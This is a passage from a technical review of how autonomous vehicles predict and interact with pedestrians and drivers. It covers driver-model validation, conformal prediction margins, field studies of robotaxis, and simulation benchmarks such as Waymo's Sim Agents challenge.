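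Here the car creates the danger and relies on the driver to yield. Assuming that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb is different, because the pedestrian can do so without noticing the car. A safety case for such a planner needs evidence of how often drivers fail to yield when a car moves in front of them like this.

A safer design uses the forecast to decide when a merge is worth trying, and a separate check to decide whether it is safe. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe layer could do this check. The car would start merging only when it had a verified way of backing out, so a wrong forecast would usually just delay it. But it would reject some merges that human drivers make successfully every day.

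Cars can also adapt to people without pressuring them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a car that responds to the other driver's behaviour at junctions where it is unclear who should yield. Its design draws on data from human drivers at such junctions. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had more positive experiences with it than with a car that always yielded or one that never did. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to exploit cars that always yield. An adaptive car may discourage this, but the study did not test for exploitation.

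### How accurate a driver model needs to be

A single set of weights cannot describe both generous and selfish drivers. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) used software that estimates each driver's social value orientation, which is how much the driver values other people's outcomes. The software compares the driver's observed movements with what drivers of different orientations would have done, then predicts the rest of the encounter as a game between the car and the driver. Including orientation cut the error in predicted paths by 25% on recordings of American motorway traffic.

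A driver model can make a serious mistake even when its average error is small. If a driver changes lanes and the model's version of that driver hits a lorry in the next lane, the two paths may be less than a metre apart. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) therefore recommend checking first whether a model chooses the same manoeuvre as a human, and then whether it keeps similar safety margins. They note that Schwarting and colleagues reported only mean squared errors, which give rudimentary information about how well a model captures human behaviour.

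They applied the two checks to a driver model that they had rebuilt from the 2016 work of Sadigh and colleagues. From drone recordings of German motorways, they took 5,581 changes into the lane on the left. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them. For each of the other 3,279, they fitted the model to that one lane change, returned it to the starting position and gave it perfect knowledge of how surrounding vehicles would move. The human driver had changed lanes every time. The model did the following:

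| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

When the model did change lanes, it did so later than the human drivers. Its average closing rate at that moment corresponds to hitting the vehicle ahead in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the humans.

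Many of the collisions happened because the model penalises a driver for entering a zone of fixed size around another vehicle. People who move into a gap in a busy lane often enter such a zone, and the fitting procedure can match this behaviour only by giving the driver a weak aversion to collisions. The fitted model then stays in its own lane, where the penalty is lower, and runs into the vehicle in front.

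The result counts against this model, but the test was unusual because the model planned only a fifth of a second ahead and each version learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues think more data would help only slightly, because they trace the problem to how the model represents collision risk. They did not connect the model to a car's controller, so they cannot say which errors would be dangerous. They accept that an inaccurate model may still be good enough if the controller remains safe when the predictions are wrong, provided that somebody works out how large an error the controller can tolerate.

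Markkula and Dogar (2022) make a similar argument about human-robot interaction in general. Nobody can model all of human behaviour, so they suggest concentrating on the aspects that most affect whether the interaction succeeds. Identifying those aspects takes research of its own, and they will differ between settings. When a pedestrian is at the kerb, for example, predicting whether they will set off before the car has stopped may matter much more than predicting exactly where they will walk within the crossing.

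Accuracy figures also combine errors with very different consequences. If a model wrongly predicts that a driver won't yield, the car waits unnecessarily, but if it wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, the car may pull out in front of them. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, with one making the dangerous error in 1% of encounters and the other in 9%.

Researchers disagree about how much theory to build into such models. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compared a learner that assumes people pursue goals with one that treats them as a black box. It tested both on a simulated driver that exactly matched the first learner's assumptions, then on one that violated them. The built-in theory helped most when there was little data, but the black-box learner did better once it had plenty. Dangerous encounters are rarely recorded, so the advantage with little data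 supports Markkula's case for cognitive models.

### Trusting the model less when a person departs from it

Fisac and colleagues (2018) proposed a way for a robot to respond when its model of a person stops predicting their behavior well. The model gives each possible action a value *Q* based on how well it serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *β* represents confidence in the model. The person is almost certain to take the best action when *β* is high, and all actions are about equally likely when *β* is near zero. The robot updates its estimate of *β* as it watches the person.

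Suppose a pedestrian can continue along the pavement, with value 0, or turn towards the road, with value −2. The car starts with 95% belief in *β* = 3 and 5% in *β* = 0.1, so it predicts a turn with a probability of about 2.5%. If the pedestrian turns, the car's belief in *β* = 3 drops to about 9%, and the predicted probability of another move towards the road rises to 41%. The car now allows for many more possible movements, although it has not identified why the pedestrian turned.

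Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying near a walking person. The method's main weakness in traffic is that confidence falls only after the person departs from the model. If a pedestrian turns towards the road when the car is already too close to stop, the update comes too late. Low confidence also widens the region that the car avoids, so in a crowd it may bring back the freezing robot problem.

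### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a safety margin. It treats the predictor as a black box and makes no assumption about how people decide. Suppose engineers record 199 encounters with pedestrians and, for each one, the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the next three seconds. They want the margin to be too small in no more than 5% of future encounters.

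1. They sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest.
2. They multiply 199 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 190.
3. They use the 190th smallest error as the margin. If it is 0.9 metres, the car stays at least 0.9 metres further from the predicted positions than it otherwise would.

The reasoning is the same as for the maximum speeds in the Aachen recordings. If the next encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of falling in the first 190. Exchangeability is the only requirement, so this probability holds even for a bad predictor, though the margin will be large.

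The guarantee has three limits. First, lower miss rates require more data. With 199 errors, engineers cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 200, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 recorded encounters. Second, the 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings, so the true rate for one particular set of 199 could easily be 3% or 7%. Third, it is an average over people. If children make up 2% of pedestrians, the guarantee could still hold even if the margin were too small for every child.

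### When the car's driving changes the errors

Policy-induced shift breaks the guarantee because the new encounters no longer follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose that under the old software 4% of pedestrians set off early, each causing a prediction error above 0.9 metres, and that other surprises bring the total miss rate to 5%. The engineers then make the car slow down sooner near crossings. More people read this as yielding, and 12% now set off early. With the margin still at 0.9 metres, the miss rate rises to about 13%.

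The margin itself can cause such a shift. A car with a wider margin drives differently, pedestrians respond to the difference, and their response produces new errors, which require another margin. Engineers can collect new recordings after each update, but until they have enough, the car drives among people without a valid guarantee.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes adjusting the margin before each update. Engineers calibrate the margin on data from the current software, then enlarge it by the most that the planned update could change the errors. If each 1 m/s change in the car's speed can shift a pedestrian's position by at most 0.2 metres, an update that changes the speed by 2 m/s adds 0.4 metres to the margin. The paper also gives conditions under which repeated updates converge, and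 tests the method on a simulated car and pedestrian.

The repair replaces exchangeability with an assumption about how strongly people respond to the car. This assumption is easier to state and check, but it may not hold for someone deciding whether to cross. If the car brakes slightly earlier, a pedestrian who would have waited can start walking instead, and two seconds later they may be 3 metres from where they would have been. A bound that allows for this would be so large that the car could hardly pass anyone at a kerb.

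Another fix, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. Over a long period the miss rate settles near its target even if people's behaviour changes, but the misses can still cluster. A fleet could meet its 5% target for the year and still miss much more often than that in the weeks after each software update, when people are least used to the fleet's new behaviour.

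### Reasoning about intentions with language models

The predictors above mostly work from positions and speeds, which sometimes aren't enough to anticipate a hazard. If a ball rolls into the road, there may be no child in view whose movement the car could extrapolate. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for large language models, including ones that take images as well as text. Such a model has learned from its training data that a child may follow a ball, and can recommend slowing down.

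Yu and colleagues divide driving into three levels. The lowest is basic perception and control, and the middle is reacting to nearby road users. The highest includes social common sense, traffic law and other people's intentions, and they regard it as the main barrier to higher automation. They cite ORION (2025), a recent system that adds explicit reasoning to path prediction. Its developers had observed that failures often came from misinterpreting how road users affect one another rather than from sensing errors.

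Language models reason slowly, while a car's controls need decisions within milliseconds, a conflict that Yu and colleagues call unresolved. If a car had to wait two seconds for a model's answer before braking, its stopping distance from 50 km/h would grow from 23 to 44 metres. Engineers can avoid this by letting the language model suggest manoeuvres while a faster layer checks them, as SanDRA does with reachable sets.

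The safety case can then rely on the fast layer, but only for the dangers that layer covers. If its design assumes that nobody will run out from behind the parked cars, only the language model's advice makes the car slow down for the ball, so engineers would need to know how often the model gives that advice in time. Yu and colleagues find that methods for verifying the real-time safety and social compliance of these systems are still missing. They see a trend towards systems that explain their reasoning. Engineers can inspect these explanations, but a plausible explanation does not prove that the stated reasons determined what the car did.

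### Social identity with a formal guarantee

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) combines a prediction about people's social behaviour with a formal guarantee. Its example is a rescue robot in an emergency evacuation. When the robot finds someone who has fallen, it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call one of the few professional first responders. According to social identity theory, people tend to follow the values and expectations of groups they feel part of. A survivor who has come to feel part of the same group as the victim is therefore more likely to help.

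A predictor estimates the probability of this from observable cues, such as what the survivor says. The software builds a small model of the decision that includes the robot's options, the survivor's possible responses, and the time and cost of each. It then looks for a strategy with the lowest expected cost, subject to

P(the safety goal is reached within the limit) ≥ *p*.

Suppose a willing survivor takes two minutes to help. If the survivor refuses, the robot loses one minute and then has to call a responder, who takes four. With a 70% chance of agreement, asking first is faster on average, taking 2.9 minutes compared with 4 for calling at once. But if help must arrive within 4.5 minutes with at least 90% probability, the robot must call the responder at once, because asking first meets the deadline only 70% of the time. If the predictor wrongly puts the chance of agreement at 92%, the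 software will choose to ask and report that the requirement is met, although the real probability is still 70%.

Lestingi and colleagues tested the method in 4,000 runs of a separately developed evacuation simulator. With 800 people and nine responders, evacuations were shorter than with no robot, a robot that always asked survivors for help, or an earlier identity-based method without guarantees. They took about as long as when the robot always called responders, but with fewer calls. Across a broader range of conditions, most of these differences were statistically significant but negligible. The model's predictions of whether help would arrive in time had precision and recall of at least 93%.

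In another test, a survivor could help either a child or another victim, but not both. When the software minimised only the time taken, it did not consistently make the child's rescue more likely. When the researchers made prioritising the child an explicit safety goal, the probability of the child's rescue rose substantially and the task took slightly longer.

All the people in these tests were simulated, and the predictor had learned from 100 runs of the same simulator. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions, and someone must build the model and formalise the safety requirements by hand. Computing a strategy took under half a second on average for up to two people, but about 2.25 seconds for the largest case. That longer time is acceptable when help is minutes away but too slow for a car approaching a crossing. The software can retrain its predictor when accuracy falls,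 which offers some protection if people's behaviour changes. Lestingi and colleagues leave the effect of predictor errors on the guarantee to future work.

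## Experiments and field studies of people meeting driverless vehicles

Data on how people behave towards human drivers apply to driverless cars only if people treat the two alike. Researchers have tested whether they do, using disguised drivers, virtual streets, a very slow research vehicle and recordings of robotaxis (driverless taxis in public service). Most people walk in front of a driverless car much as they would in front of any other car. But they may look at it for longer, some drivers seem to cut in closer, and a few people deliberately make it stop.

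### A driver disguised as a seat

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied reactions to driverless cars while Californian law still required a person at the wheel. The driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat, looked out through sheer fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car carried dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study, because a hidden person does the machine's work.

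The team filmed 67 people on Stanford's campus, 49 at a car-park exit where pedestrians had priority and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. A coordinator radioed the driver so that the car reached the crossing just as somebody was about to cross. The car drove conservatively on the first day, but on the second it approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved again after stopping.

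Of the 30 people interviewed afterwards, 24 had noticed the car had no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself. Only two of the 67 people walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on the second day. The others took ordinary paths, though some hesitated. One pedestrian described waiting to see what the car would do, setting off, and stopping again when it started to move. This resembles the failure described earlier, in which a car releases its brake just as a pedestrian decides that it is yielding.

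Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers can expect most pedestrians to behave normally and may not need special lights or robotic faces. That conclusion is reasonable for design, but a safety case needs more evidence. The study did not compare the car with one that had a visible driver, so the two people who walked around it might also have avoided a human who drove jerkily. Behavior that none of the 67 people showed could still occur in about one encounter in 22. Novelty may also have made people more tolerant. One person said they would have reacted very negatively to a human who drove like that, but found the autonomous car interesting.

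*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) used the same method with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than single pedestrians did, but looked at a normal car for less time. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because people can take their usual path while watching the car more closely. If the extra attention comes from curiosity, it may fade as people get used to driverless cars, making later encounters less safe than the first.

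In a later study, *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), each cyclist passed the same vehicle eight times, and the driver wore the seat costume for half of the encounters. The researchers did not tell participants that the vehicle might be driving itself until just before the last four. Comparing the first four encounters with the last four can show whether people respond to the missing driver or to being told about automation.

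### Playing chicken at walking pace

Virtual reality lets researchers stage encounters that would be too dangerous on a road. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), 22 people tried 328 times to cross in front of vehicles that moved in unexpected ways, sometimes to deter them from crossing. The results fit the observation at Stanford that most people still cross in front of a vehicle that has just moved towards them. But a virtual car cannot injure anyone, so people may take risks they would avoid on a street.

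Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues have measured how much risk people accept over several years of studies. Their model, Sequential Chicken, treats the crossing game as a series of quick decisions. The pedestrian and the vehicle approach the same point along a row of squares, and on each turn both choose to advance one square or two. They lose time if they arrive late, and they receive a fixed penalty, also measured in seconds, if they arrive together. Solving the game backwards from the meeting point gives each side's probability of slowing down on each turn. That probability rises as they get closer but never reaches one, so neither side can count on the other to yield.

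The group tested the model first with board games, then with people walking in a laboratory and in virtual reality. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used the model to control a real vehicle carrying one passenger. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and pedestrians had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. The software had to ignore pedestrians when detecting obstacles, or the vehicle would have stopped for them. The passenger therefore held a switch that cut the power when released.

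Each of 27 people made 20 crossings. The pedestrian won 57% of the contests, but this figure is weak evidence of how assertive people are, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The distance at which people gave way is more useful. They almost never gave way 4 metres from the meeting point and had nearly always given way by the time they reached it, as the model predicts. In the last metre they were more cautious than the model predicts.

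The collision penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds. In the earlier crossing game, someone who loses one second by waiting and three in a collision will step out unless the car is more than one-third likely to keep going. People value their lives at far more than three seconds, but this vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and the participants knew that a person could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a close approach as well as a collision. The earlier laboratory and virtual-reality studies also found surprisingly low penalties, so data from such settings probably overstate how readily people step out on a real street.

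Soni and Fox want vehicles to use this discomfort by sometimes coming unpleasantly close, which would give people a reason to let them pass, with little or no risk of a collision. The risk may be that low at 0.2 m/s, but at 30 km/h a car close enough to make someone uncomfortable has little room left if they stumble. Developers would have to count this in the safety case as a hazard they added on purpose.

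In three of the 540 crossings, the passenger had to make an emergency stop. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Millard-Ball predicted the same response to software that always stops. These three cases hint that people may learn to exploit a vehicle that always yields, but the experiment does not show this because no group of participants faced one.

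### Drivers who meet an automated car

There are fewer studies of drivers than of pedestrians. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* lists experiments on following, overtaking, junctions and narrow passages, most of them in simulators. In some, participants are told that a person is driving a car that a computer actually controls, which is the reverse of the hidden-driver trick.

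*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes experiments with Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt, in which drivers felt more comfortable following the automated car and left shorter gaps. Other researchers replied that drivers respond to their trust in the technology, regardless of how the car drives. The disagreement matters for a safety case because engineers can change the gaps through software if the car's movements cause them, but if trust is the cause, a news story about a crash could suddenly change how drivers behave.

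Combining the two deceptions would help to settle this. Drivers would meet a car that drives either cautiously or like a typical human, and would be told that either a person or a computer is driving it, with one group for each of the four combinations. Any difference between groups that saw the same driving would have to come from what they believed about who or what was driving.

The largest comparison on real roads is by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars for drivers cutting in just ahead of either the Waymo or a nearby human-driven vehicle.

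| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical gap ahead of the Waymo was 2 metres shorter, and most of the difference remained among cars at similar speeds. The study offers two explanations: drivers exploit a car they expect to give way, or they have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably. Very short gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

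Both explanations may be unnecessary. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger speed advantage as a higher closing speed, but a car that enters the lane faster than the car behind it pulls away. A driver who is pulling away can safely move in closer, and the researchers matched the two groups on the speed of the car behind, not on the difference in speed. They acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to leave more room may also affect which gaps drivers take. Some of the measurements also look doubtful. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry, which is impossible if both measure the same distance.

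The Waymo was gaining on the other car as it entered the lane in only 61 of the 706 cut-ins, and these matter most for safety. In one that the paper replays, a car 12 metres ahead in the next lane moves into the Waymo's lane and brakes. After 2.5 seconds the gap is 5 metres and the Waymo is closing at 4.4 m/s; at that rate they would collide in 1.1 seconds. The Waymo slows, and the gap settles at about 5.5 metres.

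The recordings do show that drivers typically cut in much closer than the RSS distance, whether the car behind is a Waymo or driven by a human. If we take the medians as a typical cut-in and use the values from the earlier worked example, the RSS formula requires about 18 metres ahead of the Waymo and 13 metres ahead of the human driver. A car therefore cannot treat a cut-in inside the RSS distance as a rare breach by a reckless driver.

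### Displays that announce what the car will do

Some designers want to replace the driver's nod or wave with an external display. In a trial at the University of Nottingham, reported in *I, AV*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues observed 520 pedestrians meeting a car with a hidden driver. The car's light strip showed designs ranging from a simple pupil to an expressive face with messages such as "I have seen you" or "I am giving way", according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars may prove most*.

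A message that the car has seen someone can be true even if the car cannot stop for them, but a pedestrian may take it as permission to cross. "I am giving way" tells pedestrians what the car will do, but if two people are waiting, each may think the message is meant for them.

Evidence on whether displays help is mixed. *It's just another car driving*, by Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, cites experiments by Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which pedestrians crossed earlier when the car had a display, because they trusted it more. It also cites at least six studies in which displays had no effect on crossing. In field trials, many people did not notice the display.

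Crossing earlier because of a display saves time if the car stops but is dangerous if the display is wrong. Suppose a fleet shows "I am giving way" 100,000 times a day and is wrong once in 10,000 times, perhaps because the car was slowing for something else. That makes ten wrong messages a day. If half of all pedestrians check the car's movement before they step out, the other half will act on five of those messages. A safety case that counts a display as a benefit therefore needs evidence about how people behave when it fails.

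Many trials cannot supply that evidence. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises an earlier trial that found people more willing to cross when the car had a display and drove slowly, although the pedestrian never crossed in front of it. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes a Japanese experiment on whether people need instruction to use a display. The car averaged about 4 km/h in a closed car park, slow enough for a pedestrian to correct almost any misunderstanding.

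### Stopping, hesitating and creeping forward

In experiments, researchers decide in advance what the vehicle does, whereas video of cars in service can show misunderstandings that nobody planned. For *The Halting Problem*, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). They studied short sequences in depth instead of counting events across the whole set.

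The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* reports that driverless cars most often responded to unusual events by halting in the road, even in quite banal situations. Halting can look like yielding, but it can also block the road. According to the article, stopping in front of a fire engine creates its own hazard.

Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvre can end with the car standing still in a suitable place. The videos show that a place can be free of collisions and still be unsuitable, because an emergency crew needs to work there.

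Brown attributes part of the difficulty to timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he explains that people show their intentions by driving slowly or quickly, and that computers struggle with this kind of exchange. If a car slows down only because its software is uncertain, other people may still look for an intention behind it.

An incident on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, described by Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, shows how such an exchange can develop:

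1. Highway patrol officers hold back traffic behind their cars while someone clears debris from the road.
2. A driverless Waymo reaches the stopped line and edges towards an opening near the patrol cars.
3. It hesitates.
4. An officer swerves a patrol car into the opening.
5. The Waymo moves back into the stopped lane.

A human driver would probably have understood that the police were closing the road and that the opening was not meant for traffic. The officers had no contact with Waymo and could judge what the car would do only from its movement. When it crept forward, they blocked it, as they might have blocked a human driver. The car's hesitation did not assure them that it would stay back.

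Pavement robots cause similar problems. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews research in which supposedly autonomous robots got through public spaces because people cleared a path and adapted to the robots' movements. This help does not appear in a log that records only the robot's successful trips. Trautman's crowd planner relies on people making room, and these studies suggest that they usually do, at least for a small robot.

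Eighteen hours of YouTube footage can reveal a kind of misunderstanding, but not how often it happens, because people tend to upload unusual or impressive drives. The footage also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether human drivers would have caused fewer misunderstandings.

### Months and years of living with robotaxis

In a study published in 2025, Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of US cities where driverless cars operate, to learn how people behave once the cars are no longer new to them. Nineteen said that they were more cautious around the cars, 17 that they let them pass first, and 15 that they kept a greater distance. Ten mentioned taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or stepping in front of them. One described waiting until the last second and then stepping off the kerb to make the car stop, and said, "It has gotten really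 fun to play with them." A cyclist described riding slower and slower in front of a Cruise car until it stopped.

These are counts of what people brought up in conversation, so ten out of 52 does not mean that a fifth of pedestrians exploit robotaxis. The same person may also be wary at night and playful by day. The interviews do show that both responses exist among people who meet the cars regularly, and that pedestrians in a city do not all change their behavior in the same direction. A safety case based only on the average response would not account for the people who step out at the last second.

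Some obstruction is hostile. Fourteen interviewees described resistance to the cars, from online criticism to protests and attacks. SFist's *What happens when the Waymo you're riding in gets attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who trapped a passenger in a Waymo by blocking and hitting the car. Because the car was designed to avoid hitting people, it did not drive off until he had stepped far enough away.

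Drivers report exploiting the cars too. In a video covered by InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when she doesn't have priority, because Waymos wait longer. This is the cut-in problem at a junction, though one video is weak evidence of a trend. A car that follows the RSS rules would have to let her go, because it may not take a right of way that others do not give.

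The cars' behavior has also changed. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler counted more than a dozen Waymos in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that once yielded to everyone but now yield less readily to pedestrians.

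The policy-induced shift can therefore run in both directions. A resident who has learned to step out in front of the cars may keep doing so after an update makes the cars more assertive. More assertive driving may discourage people from exploiting the cars in the long run, but the first weeks after the change could be the most dangerous. None of these studies followed the same people through such a change, so how long the old habit lasts is unknown.

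### Which assumptions hold, and where

The table compares assumptions that a developer might make with this evidence, and gives a safer version of each.

| Assumption | Evidence | Safer assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians take their usual path in front of a driverless car | Supported for first encounters at low speed | They do, but may stop or turn back if the car moves unexpectedly |
| Pedestrians wait if they are unsure what the car will do | True of many people who live with robotaxis, not all | Some step out to find out |
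| Drivers cutting in leave the RSS distance | Contradicted | Most leave less, and a few then brake |
| People do not block or test the car on purpose | Contradicted in experiments and on streets | Some do, and may repeat it |
| A car that has stopped poses no danger | Contradicted | It depends on the place and on who is nearby |
| A display makes crossing safer | Unsettled | People may trust it when it is wrong |

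The numbers behind these entries may not hold in other cities, so they need checking before they are used elsewhere. Stanford's students may be unusually familiar with automation. Alhuraish and colleagues note that their recordings come from particular US cities. Those recordings also belong to a dataset described in 2021, so they cannot show how drivers behave after several more years of sharing roads with robotaxis.

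Local conditions could also change the direction of an effect. People can exploit a driverless car more easily when they recognise it as one, and 50 of Nordhoff and colleagues' 52 interviewees mentioned its conspicuous sensors. Driverless cars would be harder to recognise in a city where ordinary cars carry similar equipment. The evidence on recognition conflicts, however, since a 2022 study by Reddy and colleagues found that drivers left the same gap whether or not they could recognise the automated car.

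Cultures are easiest to compare directly in virtual reality, where participants from each culture can face identical encounters. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) varies how the car brakes and how boldly other virtual pedestrians step out. Using the same encounters removes differences in road layout and traffic, but the groups may still differ in how seriously they take a virtual car. A developer entering a new city would still have to count how often local people step out, cut in or block the car, and count again once people are used to it.

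## Simulation with modelled road users and reference drivers

Developers cannot stage dangerous encounters with real pedestrians, and waiting for them to happen in traffic takes too long. In simulation they can repeat such an encounter thousands of times, using behaviour models for the other road users. A behaviour model can also represent a competent human driver, so that a regulator can compare the automated car with that driver in the same situation. If these models are wrong, the car is tested in unrealistic traffic or held to the wrong standard.

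### Why replaying a recording fails

The simplest way to fill a simulated street is to replay recorded traffic, with the new driving software controlling one car. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, the replayed road users cannot respond when that car behaves differently. Suppose the car in the recording travels at 15 m/s with a van 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 3 m/s² to 10 m/s because of a pedestrian near the kerb. The replayed van continues at 15 m/s and hits the car about five seconds after the braking starts. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down, so the collision is not evidence against the software.

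Replay can also hide a danger. If a pedestrian in the recording waited because the original car was approaching fast, the replayed pedestrian will wait even when the new software slows the car. The simulation then cannot reproduce a misunderstanding in which the car and the pedestrian both set off.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed traffic seems far more aggressive than real people, because nobody ever gives way. Simulated drivers that follow simple hand-written rules are too accommodating. One example is the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. A car that cuts in carelessly may look safe among such drivers because everyone behind it brakes in time.

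### Road users that react

A learned model of road users generates the next movement for each of them from the map and everyone's recent movements. The simulator moves everyone, including the car under test, and feeds the new scene back into the model. In Waymo's challenge, this happens ten times a second. The model samples from a range of likely movements, so a driver may yield in one run and not in the next.

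Small errors build up because each step starts from positions the model itself produced. In the simulator from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the share of road users outside the drivable area grew to between 1.3 and 1.9 times the recorded share after eight seconds. One remedy, which only the winner of the 2023 challenge used, is to train the model on its own simulated futures so that it learns to recover from its errors.

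Most of these models learn from boxes and lines that represent vehicles and lanes. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) argue in *AutoWorld* that this leaves out some of what drivers respond to, such as the blocked view that makes them slow near a blind junction. Their simulator also learns from laser scans of the street, and they report a 36% reduction in collisions between simulated road users.

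### How the challenge scores realism

Waymo introduced its Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Only one future was ever recorded, so the organisers calculate how probable that future is according to the simulated ones:

1. They measure nine features of each road user's behaviour. Four describe motion (such as speed), three describe interaction (such as the distance to the nearest object) and two describe position on the map (such as leaving the road).
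2. For each feature, they turn the simulated futures into a histogram, which assigns a probability to each range of values.
3. They look up the probability *p*(*t*) of the recorded value at each of the *T* moments and combine these into *m* = exp[(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*t*)], the geometric mean.
4. They average *m* over the features, with collisions and leaving the road counting double, and then over all the scenarios.

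Suppose a simulated car spends 60% of its time at 10 to 11 m/s and 15% at 11 to 12 m/s, while the recorded car spent half its time in each range. The score for speed is √(0.60 × 0.15) = 0.30. An exact copy of the recorded car would spend half its time in each range and score only 0.50. This is why a perfect replay of the true future scores well below 1 overall.

| Simulated traffic | Score in 2023 | Score under the 2025 rules |
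|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.399 |
| Best learned model | 0.645 | 0.787 |
| Replay of the true future | 0.722 | 0.833 |

The columns are not comparable, because Waymo has changed how it measures several features and added red-light violations. Lu and colleagues take the 0.833 from a 2024 paper, so it may also predate the latest rules. The leading models now have almost equal scores. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, SMART-R1 scores 0.7855 and TrajTok 0.7852, and AutoWorld reports 0.7865. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

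Traffic simulators with hand-written rules do better than one might expect. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a long-established example, a score of 0.653 under the 2024 scoring rules. SUMO also needs far less computing power than data-driven simulators.

### What a realism score leaves out

A model can score well and still be useless for rare dangers. Suppose a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop in one of every 10,000 recorded scenarios, and a model never produces this behaviour. Even if the model scores zero on that scenario, its average falls by no more than 0.0001, a third of the gap between the scores of SMART-R1 and TrajTok. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying recordings contain few examples of extreme behaviour.

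Some entrants made the problem worse by discarding simulated futures that ended in a collision. Real traffic includes distracted drivers, so a realistic simulation should sometimes show a badly driven car crashing into them. Montali and colleagues warn that this filtering can also remove collisions that the automated car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

The challenge also excludes anyone who comes into view after the simulation starts, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked van, one of the main hazards at the kerb.

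Another gap is how people adapt to the automated car. Entrants simulate this car too, and the scoring rewards them for imitating its recorded behaviour, as it does for other road users. A high score therefore shows that the simulated people behave realistically around a car that drives much like the recorded one, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to a car that brakes earlier or yields less. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving software the entrants have not seen, which would at least show whether the simulated people respond sensibly.

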